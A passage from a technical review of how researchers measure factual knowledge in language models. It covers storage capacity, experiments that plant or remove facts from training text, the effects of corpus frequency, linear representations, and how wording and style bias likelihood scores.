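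Architecture had little effect on how much a model stored when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but it mattered more at 100 appearances. At 1,000, LLaMA and Mistral models matched GPT-2, except at very small sizes, and so did a GPT-2 with no MLP layers, where many researchers had thought transformers store facts. At 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral. Allen-Zhu and Li made LLaMA more like GPT-2 one part at a time and traced the gap to its gated MLP, a variant that is harder to train. Removing GPT-2's MLP layers at 100 appearances reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, lost little capacity. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much at 1,000 appearances and 1.5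 times as much at 100.

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used the same biographies, each shown 100 times, to compare transformers with linear models, which compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Allen-Zhu added the same small component for mixing neighbouring tokens to every model. The linear models then stored about 40% more knowledge than the transformers, but the transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. Overall perplexity on ordinary text would combine these two abilities in one number.

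Later estimates of capacity differ widely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens and measured how many bits the trained models saved in encoding those sequences. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows their method with random labels and reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range for language models. I doubt that one constant explains all these figures, since the models had different things to store and trained for different lengths of time.

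*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model, can store at least 2.00 bits per parameter. It also gives an example of loss falling with nothing stored. The tests used random sequences that carry 704 bits each. In one run on a small Qwen model, training cut the code length of random sequences the adapter had never seen from 1,068 to about 840 bits, because the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. No training sequence had a code length below 704 bits. The 21% drop in loss, taken alone, could be mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

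### Planting facts in a real training run

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead added invented facts to the ordinary training text of OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training text and intermediate checkpoints. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's training from a checkpoint, with the passages mixed into the usual text. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and others only once.

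For each passage, Chang and colleagues wrote 15 incomplete sentences, 1,800 in all, and tracked the log-probability of the missing span at every step. The sentences tested three depths of learning:

- **Exact sentence:** a sentence copied from the passage, such as one saying that Mars underwent political reform under "Zorgon's leadership".
- **Paraphrase:** the same statement in other words, ending in the same span.
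- **Inference:** a new sentence that the model could complete only by combining several statements from the passage.

The log-probability of the span rose sharply at all three depths soon after the model saw a passage, then fell until the model saw the passage again. Part of each gain remained, so the gains added up. After the last appearance, the share of the gain that remained fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of elapsed steps doubled. When a study compares facts at a single checkpoint, one fact can therefore look better known than another simply because the model saw it more recently.

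The jump was largest for exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for inferences. Since the exact sentence and its paraphrase end in the same span, the gap between them shows how much the familiar wording helped. This gap almost disappeared when the model had seen ten different paraphrases of the passage. Identical repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrases on all three, but the gains tended to fade faster, and both methods had reached similar levels by the end of the run. In the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after identical repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. In the latest checkpoint, however, the gains on inferences faded faster after paraphrases (0.19 against 0.16).

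The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance of a fact than the 1-billion-parameter one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts more often. They also propose that if a fact's appearances are too far apart, the model forgets it before the next one and never learns it, however long training lasts.

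The rise on paraphrases is good evidence that span probability responds to more than memorised wording. The rise on inferences is harder to interpret because many of the missing spans are names that the passage introduced or repeated, such as "the Mars–Ganymede Pact". After the model has trained on the passage ten times, such a name may become more probable at the end of any sentence about Martian diplomacy, whether or not the model has learned what the pact was. Chang and colleagues measured only the correct span's probability. Also scoring a wrong name from the same passage would have helped to distinguish learning the fact from a general rise in the probability of the passage's names. They also did not test whether the model could generate the answers.

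### What invented facts leave out

When facts are invented, the probability a model assigns to them is an unusually direct measure of what it knows. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, every university is equally likely, and the sentences about each person come from the same set of templates. Only the working city can be inferred from another attribute, because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters.

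As a result, the experiments can't show how much an answer's base rate or a sentence's style distorts the measure in ordinary text. No university in these biographies is as common as Paris or as rare as Thimphu. Chang and colleagues' passages are more varied, but one model wrote them all in one style, and their subjects were absent from OLMo's earlier training text.

Very small LLaMA models stored less factual knowledge with their own tokeniser, which splits a year such as 1991 into four digits, than with GPT-2's, which may keep it whole. Adding up the token losses makes scores comparable across tokenisers, but it can't remove a tokeniser's effect on what the model learns.

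### Removing real facts

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) tested the removal of real facts. They deleted every document in which the key terms of certain factual questions appeared together, which removed 30% of the training text, and trained a new model from scratch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out that large deletions also change how common words are and what kinds of text the model reads. A drop in accuracy after such a deletion may therefore not be due to the missing facts alone.

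Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, dealt with this by also deleting a similar amount of text at random. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on different versions of a Persian corpus, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. To get a fact right, the model had to give the true sentence a higher log-probability per token than each of four false ones, so guessing would score 20%. In one version of the test, the wrong answers were close to the right one, such as other cities in the same region. In the other, they were picked at random from the answers to the same type of question.

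| Persian training text | Correct, close wrong answers | Correct, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.2% |

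Random deletion changed almost nothing, so the drops in the other rows come from the missing facts. Deleting the sentences that contained both subject and answer caused less than half the drop caused by deleting every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues think the model also picks up facts from neighbouring sentences, for example when one sentence names a person and the next names the city. Some of the knowledge that remained after the stricter deletion probably comes from the English text, which still contained the facts.

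The neutral sentences kept the subjects' names in the corpus but contained no useful information about them. They did not raise the scores, which suggests that familiarity with a name is not enough for the model to rank the right answer first. The comparison is imperfect because training on many near-identical sentences may itself have harmed the model.

The choice of wrong answers had a large effect on scores. A model that had never read a Persian sentence about the subjects scored 42.4% against random wrong answers, not far below the 46.6% that the fully trained model scored against wrong answers close to the right one. Random wrong answers can make it easier to guess from a name, since a Persian name suggests an Iranian city and a random list may contain only one Iranian city.

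Nadkarni and colleagues found a similar pattern in English. They identified facts that OLMo 2 models had just begun to get right, replaced the relevant documents in the stretch of training text immediately before that point, and repeated training on that stretch. Replacing the documents that mentioned both subject and answer lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either of them stopped the learning completely, but meant changing between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. When they moved documents that mentioned both subject and answer to an earlier point in training, the models got more of the facts right earlier. These models ranked answers by probability, so this is direct evidence that the ranking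 depends on what the training text contains about particular subjects.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) suppressed the training signal linked to named entities throughout pretraining. The resulting models could recall almost no facts but remained good at answering questions about a text they were given. General language skill is therefore not enough for good factual recall.

### Why deleted facts survive

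Of these experiments, the one by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence* found the weakest effect of removal. They trained GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that supported facts in BEAR. They considered only facts whose subject and answer appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, and counted a fact as learned only if the true answer ranked first in all three of its templates. For each fact that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both the subject and the answer. If either had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other.

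Filtering the training text lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, in a model trained on a general corpus, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, in one trained on Wikipedia. These net changes are small because gains partly offset the losses. On the general corpus, the full model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the filtered model lost 52 of those, or 46%. Given the small net drop, it must also have gained about 30 facts that the full model had got wrong. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model had got right, and gained roughly 158 others.

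Some of this movement is probably chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and shuffled the text differently each time. Nadkarni and colleagues saw results vary even between repeated runs on identical text. Sindlinger and colleagues also give another explanation for the gains. Deleting sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals, so "Prague" can now rank first for the Czech Republic. A ranking score can therefore improve even though the model has learned nothing new about the country in question.

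The correct rankings that remained after filtering are just as much of a problem for the idea that a correct ranking shows stored knowledge. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as those that used an unusual form of a name. *From Data to Knowledge* also reports correct answers for facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text, and attributes them to the base rates of the answers and to related facts.

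Sindlinger and colleagues mainly wanted to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given output. Among the ten sentences with the most estimated influence on each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only the subject or only the answer, and 19% mentioned both. These shares are rough, because influence functions are approximations and sentences with only one of the names are far more common. Still, they suggest how an answer can stay probable after the sentences that state the fact are removed from the training text, since the city's name appears there many times in other contexts.

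## Corpus studies: how often a fact, a subject and an answer appear

Planting or deleting facts requires training a model, which is expensive. A much cheaper method is to take a finished model whose training text is public, count how often that text mentions Uganda and Kampala, and check whether the model does better on facts with higher counts. This method can cover thousands of real facts, but it finds only correlations, and famous subjects tend to have high counts of every kind. Some counts reflect how many chances the model had to learn the fact, while others mainly reflect how familiar the fact's words are.

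### Four frequencies

For the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, a researcher could count:

- the subject frequency, or how often the text mentions Uganda
- the answer frequency, or how often it mentions Kampala
- the joint frequency (also called co-occurrence), or how many passages mention both
- the fact frequency, or how many passages state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda

The address of a hotel in Kampala, Uganda, adds to every count except the fact frequency. Researchers rarely measure fact frequency, because they would have to work out what each passage means. They usually count passages that mention both the subject and the answer, and some call this count "fact frequency".

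Answer frequency can distort a score even if the model doesn't know the fact. A model that has read "Kampala" very often may give it a high probability wherever an African city would fit, including in a sentence about Rwanda. Information gain removes most of this effect because it is part of the answer's base rate. Subject frequency distorts whole-sentence perplexity, because a common name adds fewer nats to the total loss. A common subject may also make the model more confident in whatever answer it gives.

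Fact frequency is different, since every passage that states the fact is a chance to learn it, as in the planting experiment by Chang and colleagues. Joint frequency can help a model learn a fact, because many passages that mention Uganda and Kampala state or imply that Kampala is the capital, but it can also make a wrong answer probable. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names appear together so often.

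A researcher therefore can't simply remove the effect of frequency. Suppose a model learns capitals only from passages that state them, so that the probability it gives the right answer depends only on the answer's base rate and the number of such passages. Adjusting for all four frequencies would leave almost nothing, and the model would seem to know no capitals even if it could name every one. The adjustment should remove the effect of popularity on the base rate and keep what the model learned from the statements. This is hard because the counts tend to rise and fall together.

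### How well counts predict recall

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. For each fact, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. They then asked the model about each fact at many checkpoints and marked a response correct if it contained the right name. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct response was weak at 10,000 training steps, r = 0.95 at 30,000 and r = 0.93 at 400,000.

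Even with a correlation this high, a fact's count doesn't reliably predict whether the model recalls it. The model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so the probability here is the share of correct responses across many facts, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual facts. When Liu and colleagues predicted recall of each fact from its count, using the best cut-off for each language, they were right in 60% to 84% of cases. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents and gave 82% accuracy, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it recalled all of them would have been almost as accurate. In Arabic, practically all the errors were the 209 facts that the model recalled even though their counts were below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute many such cases to knowledge carried over from English.

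Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared these counts directly. They labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on it. To make the labels, they combined Wikipedia's own hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entries, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The labels can therefore distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and they include mentions by alias or pronoun. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, accuracy tracked how often the subject and answer appeared together more closely than it tracked the frequency of either one or the number of views of either Wikipedia page.

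Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. But frequency didn't explain everything. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between two checkpoints, the billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of the facts it had seen more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those it had seen ten times or fewer. How passages mention a fact may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both subject and answer explicitly rather than by an alias or pronoun.

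In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. They found that recall quality rises along an S-shaped curve as the number of parameters and the topic's presence in the training data increase. These two quantities explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. Much of the remaining variance therefore seems to come from differences between families.

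### Frequency and linear representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, also found that joint frequency was the best predictor. However, they were predicting how simply a model gets from a subject to an answer internally, rather than likelihood or recall.

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers turn the name into a list of numbers, called a representation, and later layers use it to predict "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) gives nearly the same result as the later layers, whoever the subject is. To test a map, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar" instead, and counted how often such edits worked.

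Across about two dozen relations, the success rate of the edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared. In OLMo-7B, the average success rate was above 90% for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. For OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000. Still, a model can answer correctly without representing facts this way. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although only 44% of the edits worked and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

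Merullo and colleagues also used models to estimate how often answers appeared in the training text, and tested the method on held-out relations. Estimates based only on the log-probability of the right answer and the model's accuracy were typically wrong by a factor of about 67. With measures of linearity, the factor was about 8. So when the training text is unavailable, an answer's log-probability is a poor guide to how common the answer was in it.

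The ranking of the three frequencies may not hold in general. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the comparison on 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and found correlations of 0.57 for answer frequency, 0.46 for joint frequency and 0.14 for subject frequency. They used a slightly different outcome, how often the linear map gives the same answer as the model. Merullo and colleagues avoided this measure because it can be high just because a model keeps giving the same answer. With 28 relations, the gap between 0.57 and 0.46 could also easily be chance.

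### Popular answers and confidence

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring likelihood in *Popular but Wrong*, where they define a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its own answer. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models' training text is not public, so the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate how popular each subject and answer was, from the number of language editions that cover it, and how often the two appear together, from the number of articles that mention both.

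The wrong answers are the most informative, because knowledge of the right answer can't explain a high probability for a wrong one. Ni and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after accounting for other measured quantities. For wrong answers about films, the partial correlation between confidence and joint frequency ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across models, and for songs from 0.14 to 0.66. For birthplaces it was close to zero, probably because few articles mention both the player and the city. Confidence in wrong birthplaces rose slightly with the player's popularity, with partial correlations of about 0.16. A model can therefore give a false answer a high probability partly because its training text often mentions the subject, or the subject and answer together.

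Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but this depends on the type of question. When ChatGPT gave a wrong birthplace, the cities it named were covered in a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the right ones. For songs the difference was small, 39 against 31.5. For films, the wrong directors were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21.

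### Why appearing together is not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned which words go together has also learned the fact. They invented 20 countries, a capital for each, and an animal that each capital is famous for. Then they trained existing models further on one of two texts. One stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, and the other only referred to it indirectly. For example, a passage might give each of three cities a colour and then say that the capital of France is the green one. In these passages, the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did, so a model couldn't find the answer by learning which names go together.

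Models trained on direct statements gave the right city a much higher probability than a random one, so they would have passed a ranking test such as BEAR. But they gave the right city almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". Models trained on indirect references distinguished the two prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the facts. The table gives the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, in percent:

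| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question (which animal is this city famous for?) | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for this animal?) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison (which of two cities' animals runs faster?) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two steps (which animal is this country's capital famous for?) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

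A LLaMA 3 model with 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap on the two-step questions, 35.0% against 91.2%. The gap was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The eight-billion-parameter model answered 61.3% of the multi-step questions correctly after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references, up from 27.4% before either kind of training.

These results show a limit of fact frequency as well as joint frequency. In the direct text, every passage that mentioned a country and its capital also stated the fact, so even an exact count of how often the fact was stated wouldn't have predicted the models' failure on the harder questions. The result may not apply to ordinary pretraining, where common facts appear in far more varied text. Zhang and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them further on a small set of artificial sentences, and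 they suggest that pretraining may succeed because it provides this variety.

Some developers nevertheless use joint frequency as a rough sign of truth. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a training reward based on how often the words of each sentence's subject and object appear close together in Wikipedia, regardless of the relation between them. The paper treats this count as only a weak signal, and rightly, since a sentence that wrongly named Entebbe as Uganda's capital could also earn a reward.

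A strong association can also prevent a model from using facts it has stored. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that could fit either of two scientists and a further fact that ruled one out. A model might have to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi after reading that the person did not formulate special relativity. Eight configurations of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In 36% to 80% of these errors, depending on the configuration, the model answered correctly when asked separately about the relevant fact for each scientist.

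Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which a common association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighs the rarer one that the question requires. However, they assume that the question itself doesn't change how plausible each association is to the language model, so frequency determines the answer almost by definition. They couldn't count the associations in the training text. In the simplest version of the idea, models just prefer famous names, so they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but every configuration made fewer. With its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 8.2% of these cases and 13.5% of the others. Perhaps models know more about famous scientists and so can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations with particular awards, institutions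 and fields, but they haven't measured those either.

### Matching, regression and balanced answers

The simplest way to control for frequency is matching, which means comparing only facts with similar counts, such as two capitals with equally popular Wikipedia pages. Matching requires no assumption about how frequency affects the score, but the researcher has to leave out facts that have no match, and these are often the most common and the rarest. Page views are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, as Gottesman and colleagues' comparison suggests. Matching on joint frequency is more precise, but it removes much of the difference in what the model had a chance to learn. That suits a study of whether, say, wording affects the score when exposure is equal, but it is less suitable for finding out which facts the model has learned.

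Regression keeps all the facts and estimates how much each count contributes. With $c_s$, $c_a$ and $c_{sa}$ as the subject, answer and joint frequencies, a simple version is

$$\ln p(a \mid s, r) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln c_s + \beta_2 \ln c_a + \beta_3 \ln c_{sa} + \varepsilon$$

where the $\beta$ terms are numbers to estimate from the data and $\varepsilon$ is what the counts don't explain. Suppose that $\beta_1$ is 0, $\beta_2$ is 0.2 and $\beta_3$ is 0.5, that Paris appears 1,000 times as often as Thimphu, and that Paris appears with France 100 times as often as Thimphu does with Bhutan (all made up). Paris then gains 1.4 nats over Thimphu from answer frequency and 2.3 nats from joint frequency. A researcher who wants to measure knowledge should subtract the 1.4 nats and keep the 2.3. Using only $\varepsilon$ would discard both.

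The result depends on how accurate the counts are. If the joint frequency is a poor measure of how often the text states the fact, the regression will attribute some of the effect of those statements to the popularity of the subject and answer. Subtracting the popularity terms then removes some knowledge too. An answer's frequency in the text may also differ from its base rate in the model. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues averaged the log-probability that the model gave the first tokens of the answers after ten short generic phrases. This average correlated with their measure of linearity at only −0.11, whereas answer frequency in the text correlated with it at 0.57. Information gain measures the base rate in the model itself, so it doesn't require assuming that the base rate matches the frequency in the text.

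In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used partial correlations to separate how often the text mentions a person or thing under any name from how often it uses the particular name in the question. For example, they asked the same questions about David Guetta and about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. When they controlled for either frequency, accuracy still rose slightly with the other. Across ten models with public training data, the partial correlations were between 0.06 and 0.15 for the total frequency and between 0.04 and 0.10 for the name. For the names Wikipedia uses as page titles, the frequency of the name added nothing once they controlled for the total. Even a partial correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the remaining variation.

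Another approach is to estimate causal effects from observational data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) builds a table with a row for each combination of subject, answer, relation and wording, and records the joint frequency and whether the exact sentence appeared in the training text. It then estimates how joint frequency affects the predictions of masked models, and finds an effect. The estimate is causal only if the analysis accounts for everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, which is hard to guarantee.

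Balanced answer sets, such as the one in BEAR, are another control. Unbalanced sets can also bias prompts tuned on example facts. *SPE* (2022) describes a set of examples in which 95.6% of the answers about continents were Antarctica. A prompt tuned on them led the model to place the Marshall Islands in Antarctica and rank the right answer, Oceania, fourth. A model can still favour some answers when the test set is balanced. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) measures this bias by hiding the subject and calculating how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the possible answers. All four methods it compared favoured some answers, and tuned prompts did so more than handwritten ones.

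### Errors in the counts

All these controls need accurate counts, which are hard to get. A search for sentences that contain both "Uganda" and "Kampala" misses a passage that names the country in one sentence and "its capital, Kampala" in the next. It also counts a sentence about a flight from Kampala to northern Uganda, which doesn't state that Kampala is the capital. The deletion experiments by Oji and colleagues suggest that the missed passages matter.

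A larger search window finds more of these statements, but also more irrelevant pairs. Merullo and colleagues counted pairs within the stretches of text that the model processed together, and found about 94% as many as when they searched whole documents. Choosing between these two windows therefore changes the count little, although both are much wider than a sentence.

Matching entities by name causes more trouble. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for all of an entity's aliases and ignored capital letters, only 27% of the passages were about the right entity at the greatest search depth they tested. Searching for the exact full name raised this to 84%, but missed every passage that used another name. Their own labels stayed above 97%, according to a language model that judged samples of the passages. Requiring both subject and answer should remove many false matches, since a text about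 buffalo herds, for example, seldom mentions the quarterback Josh Allen. It can't recover passages the search missed.

Missing counts can also change which facts a study covers. Nishida and colleagues had to drop every name that their program never found in the training text, because zero has no logarithm. This left 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of fact and name for the models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The dropped names probably included the rarest ones, for which frequency might matter most.

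For closed models, researchers can only estimate the counts from other sources. Wikipedia counts may rank facts roughly correctly, but they don't reveal which texts a developer filtered out, repeated or rewrote. If a model's parameters are public but its training text is hidden, Merullo and colleagues' measures of linearity can help to estimate answer frequency. Fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, they came within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. They were less useful for joint frequency. Fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, they came that close 68% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing the average.

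## Changing the words but not the fact: style, synonyms and telling names

Even an accurate count of the passages that link Uganda with Kampala does not show how those passages word the fact. A model may give "Kampala" quite different probabilities after "The capital of Uganda is" and after "Uganda's capital city goes by the name of", although both sentences state the same fact. An answer's probability may also be split among several names, and a subject's name may reveal the answer. All three can change a likelihood score without any change in the model's stored knowledge.

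### Familiar and unfamiliar prose

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes My Model Perplexed?*, tested which features of ordinary sentences go with high or low perplexity. They measured 78 features of 22,505 English sentences, such as word length and the depth of the grammatical tree, and trained a regression model to predict each sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 and BERT. Predictions from sentence length alone had a rank correlation of 0.22 with GPT-2's perplexity and 0.38 with BERT's, and the full set of features did better for both. The two most informative features were the share of content words and the presence of pronouns. Proper nouns and word length mattered more for GPT-2 than for BERT. The effect of proper nouns complicates tests of factual knowledge, because most factual sentences contain names.

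Matching sentences by how easy they are to read would not solve the problem. Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neural Language Model Perplexity Related to Readability?*, found only a weak correlation between readability and perplexity. Both studies used sentences that differed in content as well as style, so they can't show how much perplexity would change if someone reworded the same fact.

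Scoring only the answer span doesn't remove the effect of style, because the model predicts the answer from the words before it. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) collected between 94 and 178 prompts, mostly automatic paraphrases, for each of nine tasks. They compared each prompt's perplexity with the log-probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The task closest to a test of facts was translating single words, with prompts such as "The word 'dog' in French is". In all nine languages, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model tended to assign lower log-probabilities to the right translation when the prompt had higher perplexity, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48.

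Gonen and colleagues attribute this pattern to models doing better with wording they have often seen. But a prompt with low perplexity might also be clearer, and the pattern has exceptions. When the same OPT model classified film reviews, the correlation was +0.35, so less familiar prompts tended to do better. *FamiCom* (2024) combines familiarity with a measure of task complexity. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the structure of logic problems but filled them with nonsense words. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, yet it did not reliably predict how well models solved the problems.

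### Templates and natural text

Most tests of factual knowledge use short templates that few people would write in ordinary text. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 masked models on templates and on Wikipedia sentences that state the same facts. The models had to rank the right answer above every other answer in the dataset. On the larger of two collections, average accuracy was 21% with Wikipedia sentences and 11% with templates. On the smaller one, it was 9.4% and 2.5%. The order of the models also changed, with RoBERTa-large ranking seventh on the larger collection with Wikipedia sentences and twelfth with templates.

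Part of the gap probably comes from style. BERT-large had a pseudo-perplexity of 36.2 on the larger collection's templates and 6.1 on the natural sentences. But the natural sentences also contain more information. One template was "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", while the matching Wikipedia sentence gave the day and place of birth and described Tan as a Chinese singer-songwriter. A model that has never read about Tan can use those details to guess a plausible year. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that extra context helped BERT mainly when it contained the answer or let the model infer it. The comparison by Shaier and colleagues therefore gives at most an upper estimate of how much the templates' style reduced accuracy.

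Shaier and colleagues also report that perplexity and accuracy rose together on templates but moved in opposite directions on natural text. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

### Checking where the difference falls

The minimal pairs in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* hold style almost constant. One pair contrasts "Katherine can't help herself" with "Katherine can't help himself". The paper tests four models with three to seven billion parameters. Each prompt presents both sentences and labels one as correct, with the labels right in one version of the prompt and swapped in the other. The main measure is the sum of the absolute differences in perplexity on the pivotal words ("herself" and "himself"), divided by the total difference between the prompts. A value of 1 means that the pivotal words account for the whole difference.

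The pivotal words always mattered more than other words. After adjustment for the number of tokens, they explained at most half of the shift in tests of pronoun agreement and of whether a noun should refer to something living, but sometimes all of it in a test of ambiguous sentences. Full stops accounted for some of the rest in several tests. High accuracy was not associated with a high share on the pivotal words, and the paper concludes that models rely partly on cues other than the expected ones.

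That conclusion may be too strong. In a causal model, every word affects the predictions for the words after it, so changing "herself" to "himself" should alter the probabilities of the next few tokens even in a model that handles the sentence perfectly. The tests also concern language and stereotypes, not facts about particular subjects, but the method is easy to apply to facts. If a sentence about Uganda scores better with "Kampala" than with "Entebbe", a researcher can check how much of the difference comes from the name and how much from the words that follow it.

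*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) similarly tests longer texts, tracking the difference in perplexity between original and altered abstracts token by token. The original did not always have lower perplexity at the first altered word, and the version with lower perplexity sometimes switched back and forth before the end. A correct choice based on the whole abstract therefore doesn't show that the model detected the first error when it reached it.

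Asking a language model to grade answers instead may not avoid the influence of style. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether model graders overrate text that they find probable. Its bias score is the rank correlation between a text's log-likelihood and how far the model's grade exceeds the human one, so 0 means no bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.40 when judging whether a text covered all the facts in a set of data, but only 0.26 when judging fluency, where a link with likelihood is more reasonable. The likelihoods came from Llama 2 because OpenAI did not provide GPT-3.5's. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) also found that model graders prefer text with lower perplexity.

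Ohi and colleagues then showed the graders eight of the most biased examples with the human grades attached. This lowered Llama 2's overall bias score from 0.17 to 0.02 but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32.

### Averaging over paraphrases

The usual control for style is to ask about each fact in several ways and average the results. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected new wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and answer, and made others by translating a template into German and back. For $K$ wordings $t_1, \dots, t_K$ of a relation, the score of an answer $a$ for a subject $s$ is its average log-probability:

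$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p(a \mid s, t_i)$$

Their example of the software DirectX, which Microsoft made, shows how much one wording can matter. These are BERT's log-probabilities for two answers, with the averages added:

| Wording | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| ___ released the DirectX | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
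| Average | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

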